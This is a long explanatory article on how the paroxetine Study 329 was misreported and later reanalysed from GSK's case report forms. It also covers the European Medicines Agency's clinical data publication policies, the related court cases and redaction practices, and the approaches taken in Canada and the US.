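Keller, Ryan and colleagues (2001) concluded in *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression* that paroxetine is "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents". But their results table shows that paroxetine did not differ significantly from placebo on either primary outcome. Imipramine did no better than placebo on any measure of depression. They based their claim that paroxetine was effective on four other measures, and Le Noury and colleagues could not find any of these in the protocol or its amendments.

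| Measure at the end of eight weeks | Paroxetine | Placebo | P value | In the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response: Hamilton score halved, or 8 or lower | 66.7% | 55.2% | 0.11 | Primary outcome |
| Total Hamilton score (the protocol used the change) | 8.24 | 9.88 | 0.13 | Primary outcome |
| Hamilton score of 8 or lower | 63.3% | 46.0% | 0.02 | No |
| Depressed mood, one item of the Hamilton scale | 0.99 | 1.53 | 0.001 | No |
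| Depressed mood, one item of the interview | 2.37 | 2.90 | 0.05 | No |
| Clinician's rating of "much" or "very much" improved | 65.6% | 48.3% | 0.02 | No |

The stricter definition of response excludes patients whose score had halved but was still above 8, which lowers the P value from 0.11 to 0.02. In their results section, Keller and colleagues listed "response (i.e., primary outcome measure)" among the outcomes on which paroxetine had beaten the placebo. Their own table shows that this was wrong, because response as the protocol defined it had not reached significance. The abstract names the two primary outcomes and lists the four successes but doesn't mention that both primary outcomes failed, so a doctor who read only the abstract would have had no reason to suspect it.

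The article reported that 11 patients on paroxetine had serious adverse events, compared with five on imipramine and two on placebo. Ten of the 11 had psychiatric problems, and seven patients went to hospital. Keller and colleagues wrote that the treating doctors had attributed only one event, a headache, to paroxetine, and that the cause of the events therefore remained uncertain. Such judgments are weak evidence. Le Noury and colleagues found that one investigator knew a suicidal patient was on placebo but still called the event "definitely related" to treatment, on the grounds that the placebo hadn't worked.

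Keller's university, Brown, announced the results in *Paxil treats major depression in adolescents, study finds* (2001), where he called them "the first substantial evidence" of a safe and effective antidepressant for this age group. No regulator had approved paroxetine for adolescents, but American doctors may prescribe a drug outside its approved uses. *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) cites the New York attorney general's figure of more than two million prescriptions for children and adolescents in 2002. These prescriptions followed a marketing campaign that credited Study 329 with "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety". *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that the company sent the article to doctors who were prescribing the drug to adolescents, and that a writer at a medical communications firm had produced all the drafts. In the article, its authors thank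 her for "editorial assistance", and they deny that anyone ghostwrote it.

### From a lawsuit to the case report forms

In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, the suit alleged that GSK had suppressed and misreported trial data, creating the false impression that Paxil was safe and effective in depressed children. GSK settled that August. According to Doshi's *Putting GlaxoSmithKline to the test over paroxetine*, it paid $2.5 million and agreed to post online the study reports of its paroxetine trials in children and adolescents.

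For Study 329, GSK posted 528 pages on the eight-week phase and 264 on the continuation, but not the reports' eight appendices, A to H. According to the psychiatrist David Healy, who later joined the reanalysis, nobody acted on this until January 2012. Peter Doshi, a *BMJ* editor who also belonged to the Cochrane team on Tamiflu, then wrote to the attorney general's office, which contacted GSK. The company posted seven appendices with nearly 5,500 more pages, including the protocol and the listings of adverse events. Healy writes that Appendix H, which should have held the completed case report forms, was posted empty.

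In July 2012 GSK agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion to the US government over its promotion of several drugs, its failure to report safety data, and its pricing. The Department of Justice called Study 329 "the centerpiece" of GSK's efforts to market Paxil for childhood depression and said the article had distorted the results. When Jon Jureidini, a child psychiatrist in Adelaide, asked GSK's chief executive in April 2013 to help get the article retracted, the company replied that the article was not "false, fraudulent or misleading".

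In the *BMJ* that June, Doshi and others proposed a procedure, called Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT), for trials that sponsors had left unpublished or misreported. Researchers first ask the sponsor whether it will publish or correct the trial. If it does not commit to doing so, independent researchers may publish the trial themselves from the regulatory documents. They follow the trial's original protocol and keep an audit record of which document each part of their paper comes from. The first RIAT paper restored a partly published trial of cancer surgery. As far as the reanalysts of Study 329 knew, they were the first outsiders to reanalyse a trial that they considered misreported.

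GSK offered no correction, but it said it was happy for others to publish from the study reports. Jureidini announced in July that his team would do so, and also asked for the electronic patient-level data and the case report forms. For the electronic data, GSK told him to submit an analysis plan through its new request website and sign a data use agreement. Jureidini objected that a new plan was irrelevant because his team aimed to carry out the company's old one. He then submitted a plan mostly copied from the company's protocol. Doshi pointed out that this meant GSK's review panel was reviewing the manufacturer's own plan. The panel took about five weeks to approve it.

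The case report forms took longer to get. GSK said that it showed completed forms only to regulators, because they contained names and other details that could identify patients. The team replied that the blank form was already public, and that the only identifier on it that was missing from the published reports was the patient's initials. "Redacting initials is the work of minutes," they wrote. They also offered to sign an agreement not to identify anyone. The exchange continued until March 2014, when GSK agreed to share the completed forms. (This account of the negotiation comes from Doshi, who was close to the team's side. He led the RIAT call and advised the team without pay.) GSK has not made a general practice of sharing completed forms. The case report form on its list of what researchers can now request, *Study Sponsors GSK*, is blank.

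### A thousand hours at the "periscope"

GSK provided the forms, about 77,000 pages with identifying details removed, only through a remote desktop, which let the team view documents on the company's system without copying them. The team called it the periscope. Jureidini and Nardo (2014), in *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data*, complained that they had to enter several passwords repeatedly and could use only the software inside the window. Comparing spreadsheets was awkward because everything had to fit on one small screen. The forms were even harder to work with, because the team could see only one page at a time and could not print it, download it or write notes in the margin.

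This meant that one person, the research psychologist Joanna Le Noury, had to read the forms and take notes by hand. John Nardo, a retired psychiatrist, helped with ambiguous cases. The team could not prepare packets of forms for several coders to judge independently, which would have been the obvious protection against bias. In *GlaxoSmithKline on its remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis* (Shannon, 2014), GSK's chief medical officer wrote that he was sorry the team had had difficulty with the system.

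After about a thousand hours, Le Noury had read 93 of the 275 forms. At that pace, nearly 11 hours a form, the whole set would have taken one person about 3,000 hours. The team had no grant and exchanged more than 250,000 words of email over two years. It had to choose which forms to read, and picked those of 85 participants who had left the trial and eight others who, according to the study report, had become suicidal. Even these forms were missing at least 1,000 pages, with no discernible pattern. One contained a sheet stating that pages 114 to 223 were missing, with no reason given.

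### Benefit: the company's numbers, judged by its own protocol

The reanalysts' figures on benefit agreed with those in the company's study report, but the reanalysts and the company disagreed about which figures should count. Le Noury and colleagues used the last version of the protocol, dated 1994 and amended in 1996, and left out the four added measures. They also followed the protocol's order of testing, which called for one overall test for any difference among the three groups, and for comparisons between pairs of groups only if that test was significant. The company had compared the pairs without doing the overall test first.

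Hamilton scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo (P = 0.20). Paroxetine's advantage over placebo was 1.6 points, well short of the 4 points the trial's planners had considered meaningful. The groups did not differ significantly on any secondary outcome either. Statisticians disagree about whether a test across all three groups must come before pairwise comparisons, but this does not affect the result for the primary outcomes, which were also not significant in the original article's pairwise comparisons.

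Missing data were a bigger worry, because nearly a third of the patients left before the eight weeks ended. The protocol dealt with this by carrying the last observation forward, so if a patient left in week three, her score from that week was used as her final score. This was standard in the 1990s, but it assumes that her depression would neither have improved nor worsened afterwards. Le Noury and colleagues kept the method because the protocol prescribed it, and also ran the protocol's other analysis, which used only patients who were still in the trial. The *BMJ*'s peer reviewers asked them to add multiple imputation, a newer method that fills each gap with several plausible values and includes the resulting uncertainty in the analysis. The conclusion did not depend on the method. The P values for the change in score were 0.20, 0.26 and 0.24 under the three methods, and those for response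 were 0.27, 0.13 and 0.24.

The reanalysts called paroxetine "ineffective" in this trial, which slightly overstates their results. A rough calculation from the standard errors gives a range for the true difference from about 1 point in favour of placebo to just under 4 in favour of paroxetine. A benefit as large as the trial's planners had hoped for is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Later evidence hasn't established one. *Antidepressants in Children and Adolescents* summarises a pooled analysis of 5,260 young people in which paroxetine had no clear effect (a standardised difference of −0.16, interval −0.86 to 0.54), while the related drug fluoxetine reduced symptoms (−0.51, interval −0.99 to −0.03).

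Readers could tell from the published article, without patient records, that the primary outcomes had failed. Jureidini and a colleague pointed this out in a letter to the journal in 2003. Le Noury and colleagues say that the study report was enough to reanalyse benefit, but they wanted the case report forms to reanalyse harms.

### What "emotional lability" covered

SmithKline Beecham had coded adverse events with ADECS, a dictionary that was little known at the time and is no longer available. The company's coders used the ADECS term "emotional lability" for suicidal thoughts and acts, though most readers would take it to mean mood swings. The article's table of adverse effects listed emotional lability between dizziness and hostility. Keller and colleagues explained what the term covered only in the text, where they described five serious cases on paroxetine as "emotional lability (e.g.,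 suicidal ideation/gestures)".

Le Noury and colleagues used MedDRA to recode the doctors' original words, which the company had reproduced in an appendix to the study report. The matching MedDRA terms are "suicidal ideation" and "self harm/attempted suicide". The researchers then counted the patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour and compared their count with the two earlier ones.

| Source of the count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
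|---|---|---|---|
| Article of 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's study report, eight-week phase | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis, eight-week phase and taper | 11 | 4 (one only possible) | 2 (one only possible) |

The reanalysts' comparison seems to mix two counts from the article, taking five patients on paroxetine from its text and three on imipramine from its table. The table counts patients with emotional lability, six on paroxetine and three on imipramine, whereas the text counts those whose cases were serious, five on paroxetine and one on imipramine. This changes little, since even six is about half of 11.

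Part of the increase came from how events were dated, since relabelling an event does not by itself add patients. Patients who stopped the drug came off it gradually over 7 to 17 days. The company assigned events in this taper to the continuation phase, even for people who never took a continuation-phase tablet, so an article on the first eight weeks left those events out. One participant on paroxetine attempted suicide three days after stopping the drug. The company had recorded this patient as leaving during the continuation phase because of an "adverse event including intercurrent illness". The reanalysts moved the case to the follow-up of the eight-week phase and recorded the reason as a suicide attempt. The company's report had listed no withdrawals for suicidality during the eight-week phase. Le Noury and colleagues counted five on paroxetine, two on imipramine and one on placebo.

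Coming off paroxetine may also have caused harm. The reanalysts counted 15 psychiatric events during the taper in the paroxetine group, compared with two in the imipramine group and one in the placebo group. Eight of the 15 were severe. They considered this consistent with withdrawal effects, which the original article had not examined.

The article's grouping of adverse events hid a further difference between paroxetine and placebo that anyone could have found with simple arithmetic. Keller and colleagues put psychiatric events under "nervous system" along with headache and dizziness, which were common in every group. The category had 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, less than twice as many. Headache and dizziness made up 54 of the 115 and 50 of the 65. Without them, there were 61 events on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, about four times as many. The article also listed only effects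 that occurred in at least 5 per cent of a group. A coder who splits agitation among "nervousness", "hostility" and other terms can keep each of them below such a limit. The reanalysis, which included every event and put psychiatric events under their own heading, had 103 psychiatric events on paroxetine and 24 on placebo.

The thousand hours spent on the case report forms contributed less to these findings than one might expect. Le Noury found 159 adverse events on paroxetine in the 93 forms, while the company's listings had 136, an omission of 14 per cent. The listings also omitted 13 per cent of events in the placebo group, so the omissions made every treatment look a little milder but hardly affected the comparison between them. The count of suicidal patients came from the study report and its appendices. The forms were more useful for examining why patients left. The investigators recorded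 that six placebo patients who left at the end of the eight weeks had stopped for "lack of efficacy", although their Hamilton scores met the definition of response and some were as low as 2 or 3.

### Testing the recount

Some of the reanalysts had taken a side long before they began. Jureidini had criticised the article since 2003, and a law firm had paid him for expert analysis of GSK's documents in a class action over the trial. Healy had been an expert witness for plaintiffs in cases about paroxetine. They declared these ties and acknowledged in the paper that readers might see bias in any team formed because its members doubted an earlier conclusion. The company's protocol left them little room to act on such a bias when assessing benefit, but much more when assessing harms, because it had not specified a dictionary for coding them.

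Four months later, ten of the article's original authors replied in *Response from the authors of the original Study 329* (Keller, Birmaher and colleagues, 2016). They object that the people who recoded the harms knew which drug each patient had taken, but give no evidence for this claim. Le Noury and colleagues say the coders did not know. They report that a research assistant who took no part in the coding copied the doctors' words into spreadsheets, and that the coders finished their work before anyone added the drug names. The coding from the forms, they say, was blind too. Still, blinding protects less well when a coder already knows the trial, as Healy, one of the coders, did. The better safeguard is that the team put its spreadsheets online, with the company's codes beside its own, so sceptics can recode the harms themselves.

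Their paper also identifies three suicidal or self-injurious cases that another reader might well classify differently. If all three patients had taken paroxetine and a stricter reader excluded them, the count would be eight patients on paroxetine and two on placebo.

Keller and colleagues also point out, correctly, that the 93 forms were not a random sample, which limits what anyone can infer from them about the other 182. They object that Le Noury and colleagues relabelled respiratory symptoms as dystonia (involuntary muscle contraction). Le Noury and colleagues did suggest that a sore throat in someone taking an SSRI can be a sign of dystonia. But they counted 42 respiratory events on paroxetine, compared with the company's 39, so they are unlikely to have moved many out of that category.

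The disagreement over statistics is more substantial. The reanalysts ran no significance tests on harms because they knew of no valid way to interpret them, and invited readers to judge the counts for themselves. Keller and colleagues emphatically reject this approach. They cite the FDA's analysis of SSRI trials in young people, in which the risk ratio for suicidality in Study 329 alone had an interval from 0.42 to 33.21. They are right that a trial of this size cannot settle the matter, but an interval that wide does not rule out a large increase in risk. Across all the trials, the FDA found nearly twice the risk on the drugs (1.96, interval 1.28–2.98), and the recount also points to a higher risk.

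The original authors say that they added the extra measures of benefit themselves, without the sponsor, and before anyone knew which patients had taken which treatment. They explain that specialists had come to see the Hamilton scale as a poor measure of mood in young people. Little documentation supports either account. The company's study report mentions an analysis plan from about two months before the unblinding, but Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for it and never received it. The explanation is also hard to square with the results, since two of the four added measures that succeeded come from the Hamilton scale. Even if every date is right, success on added secondary measures does not show that a drug is "effective" when the trial missed both primary outcomes.

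### What the regulators already knew

In 2002, without the reanalysis, an FDA reviewer wrote that Study 329 "should be considered as a failed trial" because neither drug had shown a significant advantage over placebo. According to Sasich (2015), in *Paroxetine and Study 329*, information that paroxetine was not proven safe and effective in children had been on the FDA's website since 1998, three years before the article on the trial was published. In 2003 British advisers recommended against using paroxetine for depression in under-18s. In 2004 the FDA put its most serious type of warning, about suicidal thinking and behaviour, on all antidepressants for this age group. Keller and colleagues, in their reply, quote two psychiatrists, Mark Olfson and Daniel Pine, who said that the reanalysis did not change what specialists knew about these drugs in general.

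So the reanalysis came more than a decade too late to affect the main safety decisions. But not everyone who needed to know what the regulator knew had found out. American doctors wrote those two million prescriptions in the same year that the FDA's reviewer called the trial a failure, and they could find the article far more easily than the review.

### Twenty-five years without a retraction

The journal did not retract or correct the article after the 2003 letter, the 2012 federal settlement or the 2015 reanalysis. Other researchers have cited it 451 times, some of them approvingly, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*.

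On 30 September 2025 the journal put its first warning on the article, an expression of concern, which journals use to alert readers while a paper is under review. Three weeks earlier George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families whose children died by suicide after taking Paxil, had sued the publisher Elsevier and the academy that owns the journal. He argued under the District of Columbia's consumer protection law that they were selling a fraudulent article, for $41.50 on one website and $33.39 on another, and asked the court to order a retraction. Murgatroyd and Jureidini think the suit prompted the notice. The academy told Retraction Watch only that the notice was an interim measure during its evaluation. Doshi complained that the journal did not explain in the notice what the concerns are, who is conducting the review or when it will end.

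On 24 March 2026 Judge Robert Okun dismissed the case because Murgatroyd lacked standing to sue, as Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* reports. The court did not consider whether the article is misleading. The law covers things that people buy for personal, family or household use, and Murgatroyd had not plausibly alleged that a journal article is one of them. He was free to file again with a different argument. At that point the journal's own review was still open, and he had asked the National Library of Medicine to reconsider whether its databases should include the journal.

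Murgatroyd sued again later in 2026. Demasi reports in *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329* that Murgatroyd now wants Elsevier to attach a corrective notice that customers see before they pay for the article, and no longer wants the court to order a retraction.

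## The European Medicines Agency: from refusal to routine publication

The team that reanalysed Study 329 had to get the trial's documents from the company. Regulators also hold study reports, and Regulation 1049/2001 gives any EU citizen or resident the right to request any document that an EU body holds. The body can refuse if release would harm someone's privacy or a company's commercial interests, but a strong enough public interest overrides the commercial exception. In 2007 the EMA refused IQWiG's request about inhaled insulin and a separate request from two researchers in Copenhagen, who continued to seek access.

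### Two slimming drugs and the Ombudsman

In June 2007, Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen of the Nordic Cochrane Centre asked the European Medicines Agency for the study reports and protocols of 15 placebo-controlled trials of two anti-obesity drugs, orlistat and rimonabant. They describe the agency's response in *Opening up data at the European Medicines Agency* (2011). The agency argued that competitors could exploit the reports and that no public interest outweighed this. It also said that it would have to remove personal details from 300,000 to 400,000 pages, and that what remained would be worthless to the researchers. The page estimate looked far too high, because the Danish regulator had already given the pair 56 reports on a third slimming drug, sibutramine, which totaled about 14,000 pages.

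The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. The Ombudsman's office inspected the reports and found no commercially confidential information in them. The Ombudsman cannot give agencies orders, but in May 2010 he recommended that the EMA release the documents or explain convincingly why it would not. The EMA agreed to release them that summer, and the researchers received the reports early in 2011, more than three years after they had asked. By then one of the two drugs, rimonabant, was off the market. The EMA had recommended suspending its sales in October 2008 because of its psychiatric side effects.

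Schroll, Penninga and Gøtzsche (2016) compared the orlistat clinical study reports with the journal articles on seven trials. The articles reported between 3 and 33 per cent of the adverse events that investigators had recorded, though six of the seven stated that investigators had recorded all adverse events. For one trial, the researchers counted events by hand from an appendix and found that patients on orlistat had spent an average of 22.7 days with adverse events, against 14.9 days on placebo.

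In November 2010 the EMA made its new position a general rule, Policy 0043. Under this policy, it releases study reports on request once it has finished assessing a drug. The Cochrane team working on Tamiflu was among the first to benefit. By April 2013 the agency had released about 1.9 million pages.

### What companies asked the courts to stop

Two American companies, AbbVie and InterMune, sued the EMA early in 2013 to stop it from releasing documents about their drugs. AbbVie's case concerned study reports on Humira, a drug for arthritis and bowel disease, and InterMune's concerned documents on Esbriet, a drug for scarring of the lungs. In both cases a competitor, rather than an academic, had requested the documents. In April a judge ordered the EMA not to release them until the court had ruled. A higher judge overturned those orders in November, and in 2014 AbbVie withdrew its case after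 the EMA accepted a version with further redactions. InterMune later dropped its case as well, so the court did not rule in either case on whether study reports are confidential.

The EU Court of Justice gave that ruling on 22 January 2020 in two cases. PTC Therapeutics objected to the release of a study report on Translarna, its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The EMA had already agreed to redact some information, including batch numbers, details of laboratory methods, notes of discussions with the FDA and dates that might identify patients, but PTC wanted the whole report withheld. MSD Animal Health objected to the release of toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick tablet for dogs.

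Both companies argued for a general presumption of confidentiality, which would let an agency refuse a request without examining the document line by line. EU courts accept such presumptions for a few kinds of document. The companies reasoned that a study report is valuable as a whole, even if no single page contains a secret, because a rival could use it to plan its own trials or to seek approval in a country that does not protect the original company's data. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Gerard Hogan, had sided with the companies in September 2019.

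The judges disagreed, holding that an agency may rely on a general presumption of confidentiality where one exists but never has to, and that the EMA was entitled to go through each report and decide what to withhold. The burden of proof is on the company, which must explain how releasing a passage would specifically and actually harm its interests. The harm must be foreseeable, not hypothetical. PTC had argued about the report as a whole and had not explained how releasing particular passages would harm it. The ruling did not settle how much commercial value study reports have.

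Companies still sue the agency over the release of documents, but the recent cases have not involved clinical study reports. In the annexes to its annual report, the European Medicines Agency (2026) lists the cases in which it was a defendant in 2025. Teva was trying to limit the release of scientific advice on an iron treatment, and Mylan was trying to limit the release of a safety update on a nasal spray. Biohaven wanted to delay the release of the agency's own report on a drug application that the company had withdrawn.

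### How a study report reaches the public

When documents are released only on request, someone has to know what to ask for, and only that person receives them. In October 2014 the EMA's management board therefore adopted Policy 0070, under which the agency publishes study reports without waiting for a request. The policy covers drugs that companies submit for EU-wide approval. It applies whether the EMA's committee on human medicines recommends approval, recommends refusal, or the company withdraws its application, so it includes trials of drugs that failed.

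According to the European Medicines Agency's *Clinical data publication*, a published package contains a clinical overview, a longer clinical summary and the reports on the individual trials. Each report has three appendices: the protocol, a blank sample case report form and the documentation of the statistical methods.

Work on publishing the clinical data begins while the agency is still assessing the drug. *Clinical data publication overview process and timelines* (Garrido-Lestache, 2024) sets out the schedule for a new drug. The assessment normally takes 210 days before the committee gives its opinion.

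| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 121 of the assessment | The EMA invites the company to take part and sends a draft list of documents, which the company has two weeks to agree |
| From day 181 until 30 days after the opinion | The company submits its documents with the redactions it proposes |
| Up to 47 days into the review | The EMA sends its conclusions on the redactions |
| The following 7 to 14 days | The company accepts the conclusions on commercial redactions and answers comments on anonymisation |
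| Up to 84 days into the review | The company submits the final version and the EMA publishes it |
| 120 days after the opinion | Deadline for publication |

The company has to justify each commercial redaction separately in a table. If it rejects the EMA's conclusion, it can ask the EU's General Court for an interim order. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025), the agency then publishes a version with the disputed passages still redacted and replaces it when the court has decided. A black box with a red label marks each commercial redaction in the published report, but the EMA does not publish the companies' justifications or its own conclusions on them, so readers cannot tell why a passage was redacted.

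A company may also temporarily redact the interim results of a trial that is still blinded, so that doctors and patients in the trial cannot work out who is taking the drug.

### Hiding a patient without hiding what happened to him

Personal details are harder to deal with than trade secrets, because researchers often need the details that could identify a patient. The study report doesn't name the man in the antidepressant trial who spent a night in hospital with a catheter, but the narrative of his case may include his participant number, age, country, dates and medical history. A neighbour who remembered the ambulance might recognise him from those details.

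The EMA and Health Canada, the Canadian regulator, share a form on which companies explain how they anonymised their reports. The EMA's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024) distinguish details that identify someone on their own, such as a name, from details that do so only in combination, such as age and country. Companies must remove or replace the first kind, and are supposed to measure the risk that the second kind could identify someone.

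The risk of identifying someone is usually measured by how many people share the same combination of details. If k people share it, the chance of picking out the right one is 1 in k. The two regulators encourage companies to bring this risk down to 0.09, or about 1 in 11. Suppose that three people in the trial were Danish men aged 55 to 59. Each man's risk is 1 in 3, which is far too high. If the company changes "Denmark" to "northern Europe" and widens the age band to 50 to 64, the group may grow to 12, which would lower the risk to 0.083.

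The estimated risk of identifying a patient depends on whether the company counts only the patients in that trial, all patients in similar trials, or everyone with the disease in a region. A larger population lowers the estimate, so the company can keep more of the original text. Rare diseases, small trials and trials in children need more caution, because fewer people could fit the description.

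Anonymisation done well removes little that the reader needs. The company can move all of the man's dates by the same random number of days, which hides when he was in hospital but still shows that his trouble began in the third week. It can also replace his participant number. It should keep "urinary retention", because the regulators expect companies to preserve adverse event terms in both tables and narratives. If an event is so unusual that it could identify the patient, the company may substitute a broader MedDRA term. In its questions and answers, the European Medicines Agency also tells companies that they should not normally redact whole narratives and should justify any exception.

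In *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, Ferran and Nevitt (2019) reviewed early packages and found that, in practice, companies had mostly blacked out identifying details instead of replacing them. The regulators prefer companies to calculate the risk of re-identification, and ask them to justify simply judging it "high" or "low". Yet the European Medicines Agency's annexes list 88 packages that needed anonymising in 2025, of which 40 relied on judgment alone, 31 on calculation alone and 17 on both. The agency comments on a company's method but does not formally endorse it.

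### Terms of use, and the phase that has not come

The EMA first planned to let people read the reports only on screen, without saving or printing them. The Ombudsman and many researchers objected in 2014, and the agency changed the plan before it adopted the policy. Anyone can now open an account and read the documents on screen. People who register for academic or other non-commercial research can also download and print them. All users promise not to try to identify patients and not to use the documents to get a drug approved anywhere. No panel judges their research plans, and they may publish what they find. These terms are much looser than the secrecy agreement that Roche offered the Cochrane reviewers.

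The published package omits most patient-level data, because a trial's listings of individual patients mostly sit in appendices that the policy does not cover. Companies may also remove listings of abnormal laboratory values from the body of the report, but they must keep and anonymise the other listings there. With only a package like this, Hanula and colleagues probably could not have matched the Tamiflu narratives to laboratory results.

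The European Medicines Agency (EMA) promised to publish patient-level data in a second phase, which has not begun. Its *Application of EMA’s transparency principles to the clinical study data proof-of-concept pilot* (2024) states that this phase is not in force and that the agency will consider it only "at a later stage". The agency's 2025 guidance still covers only reports. One obstacle is that the EMA has not routinely had the electronic datasets. Companies normally send it listings as PDF files, and it has been running a pilot to test whether its assessors would benefit from analysing the electronic records. Anyone in the EU can request the PDF listings under the 2010 policy, and the agency anonymises them before releasing them.

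### Four years and nine months without publication

Policy 0070 took effect on 1 January 2015 for new drugs and on 1 July 2015 for new uses of existing ones. The EMA published the first files, more than 100 clinical reports, on a new website on 20 October 2016, as the trade publication Citeline reported at the time in *It's Started*.

The agency soon fell behind. In April 2017 the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials (2017) reported that the agency was publishing about two new packages a month while its committee was giving half a dozen or more opinions a month, and the magazine expected the backlog to grow. The pace picked up, and the EMA published 54 packages on 50 medicines in the website's first year. But in December 2018 it suspended the programme. It was about to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and it put its remaining staff on work it considered more urgent.

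From 2020 the agency made an exception for Covid-19 vaccines and treatments and published their clinical data, including 46 packages in 2022. It resumed publication for other drugs only starting with the committee's opinions of September 2023, and at first only for new active substances.

The next widening covered all new applications except those for generics, biosimilars (close copies of biological drugs) and hybrids, which rely partly on another product's data. It also covered new uses and new forms of existing drugs. In its questions and answers of July 2025, the EMA dates the change to the committee's opinions of May 2025. The date of the opinion, not of the company's application, determines whether the change applies. Some EMA web pages and several law firms still give April 2025, the month the agency had planned.

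Publication still has a gap for drugs authorised during the suspension. In *Policy 0070 relaunch*, Quigley (2023) told companies that the agency did not plan to ask for the files on those drugs. The EMA had earlier intended to publish everything back to 2015. In November 2024, Quigley (2024) proposed in *Clinical data publication* that it instead publish older files only on request. In *EMA Clinical Data Publication Policy to Cover All New Marketing Authorization Applications*, the lawyers Castle, Blaney and Dirkzwager (2024) say the volume of old files forced the agency to change course. A file published on request would be open to everyone, not just the requester, but a researcher studying a drug approved in 2020, for example, is back to requesting the file and waiting for it.

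### The queue, and who is in it

In 2025 the EMA published 5,370 documents under Policy 0070. They had 2,439,274 pages in total, nearly twice as many as in the first year of publication. The documents came from 92 procedures, of which 49 were applications for new medicines, with an average of about 26,500 pages per procedure.

The agency also received 732 requests for other documents that year. According to the European Medicines Agency's annexes, it closed 475 requests, including some from earlier years. It released all or part of the requested material in 309 cases and refused in 14, ten times to protect commercial interests. In the rest, it did not hold the document, treated the request as a question, or heard no more from the person. Outright refusal has become rare, but many requests are still delayed. At the end of the year, the agency was working on 65 requests and had not started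 on another 421. At the 2025 pace, it would need almost eleven months to clear those 421 even if no new requests came in.

Most of the people asking are not independent researchers.

| Who asked in 2025 | Requests | Pages released |
|---|---|---|
| Drug companies | 336 | 68,333 |
| Universities and research institutes | 137 | 19,895 |
| Consultants | 86 | 48,697 |
| Lawyers | 65 | 18,734 |
| Patients and consumers | 47 | 11,395 |
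| Doctors and other health professionals | 29 | 30,395 |
| Journalists | 11 | 4,282 |
| Everyone else | 21 | 5,999 |

Drug companies, consultants and lawyers together made two-thirds of the requests. Some of the consultants and lawyers presumably work for drug companies, though the figures do not show how many. Academics made 137 requests, so the public does use the system, but academics' requests wait in the same queue as those from an industry with far more staff to write them.

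There is less evidence about the files that are already public. Quigley's 2023 presentation reports 23,996 views and 57,428 downloads for 2022, when the EMA was adding only Covid-19 files. Downloads are a poor measure of reading, because a person who wants one drug's package may have to download dozens of documents. They also don't show whether anyone reanalysed a trial. Interest seems to vary widely between drugs. Castle and colleagues report that the public seldom opened the files on generics and biosimilars, which helps to explain why the EMA stopped publishing them.

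### Trade secrets and privacy: how strong are the objections?

Companies can ask the EMA to redact trade secrets under Policy 0070, but the agency has accepted very few of these redactions. In the first year of publication it accepted commercial redactions on 134 of 1.3 million pages, according to ICON's *Preparing for EMA policy 0070* (2024), a guide from a company that runs trials for drug makers. The later Covid-19 files are a harder test because the products were new and competition was intense. Quigley reports that companies proposed commercial redactions in only seven of 46 packages, and that the agency accepted some in three. The accepted redactions affected 21 pages, or 0.01 per cent of the total, and concerned details of manufacturing and laboratory tests, and products that the company had not developed further. The agency rejected other proposals because the information was already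 public or the company had not explained what harm publication would cause.

The EMA wanted to publish the reports and also decided which redactions to accept, so these figures partly reflect how strict it was. They are still consistent with what the Ombudsman found in the slimming-drug reports and what the Cochrane reviewers found in the Tamiflu files.

The companies' better argument, which they made in court, is that a whole report can help a rival even if it contains no secrets. The list of requesters supports this, since competitors would be unlikely to ask so often for documents they could not use. But a rival that learns which trial designs failed may also spare patients a pointless trial, and the EMA says it publishes reports partly to prevent duplicate trials. Wanting to keep an advantage also doesn't give a company the right to withhold evidence about a drug that people are taking.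 The main commercial danger is that someone might use the report to get a copy of the drug approved abroad. The terms of use forbid this, but the EMA would have trouble enforcing them there.

Privacy deserves more weight, because patients did not choose to be in the dispute and nobody can take back a published file. The few tests of re-identification are reassuring. In *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report anonymized under EMA Policy 0070 and Health Canada regulations* (Branson and colleagues, 2020), investigators searched public sources for the participants in one anonymised report and could not confirm anyone's identity. Some of the team worked for a firm that sells anonymisation, and a single trial is weak evidence about a rare disease with forty patients in three hospitals. Privacy is a good reason to alter dates and ages, but not to withhold a table of adverse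 events.

### Canada and the United States

Peter Doshi asked Health Canada for its study reports on Tamiflu, Relenza and three human papillomavirus vaccines. The regulator insisted on a confidentiality agreement. In July 2018 a federal judge ruled that this was unreasonable and ordered it to release the documents without one.

Under regulations that Canada adopted in 2019, most clinical information in a drug application stops being confidential once the regulator has made its decision. The exceptions are narrow, such as a test method that only the manufacturer uses. Health Canada publishes new files on a public website, releases older ones on request and also covers some medical devices. This system has a firmer legal basis than the EMA's Policy 0070, which the agency's own board adopted and was able to suspend for almost five years without asking any legislature.

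In a pilot, one of the two regulators now reviews a company's redactions and both publish the result. According to the software company Instem's *Navigating the New EMA Policy 0070 Step 2*, at least 70 per cent of the documents must overlap, and the two regulators' opinions must fall within six months of each other.

The FDA has more data than either, since companies routinely send it electronic patient records, but it publishes fewer of the companies' own documents. In January 2018 it invited companies to volunteer for a pilot in which it would post the main parts of key study reports on up to nine newly approved drugs. Only Janssen took part, with the prostate cancer drug apalutamide, and the FDA ended the pilot in 2020. The FDA does publish its own reviewers' assessments of the drugs it approves. These can be very informative, as they were for Tamiflu, but they give readers the reviewer's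 analysis of a trial without the data needed to redo it.

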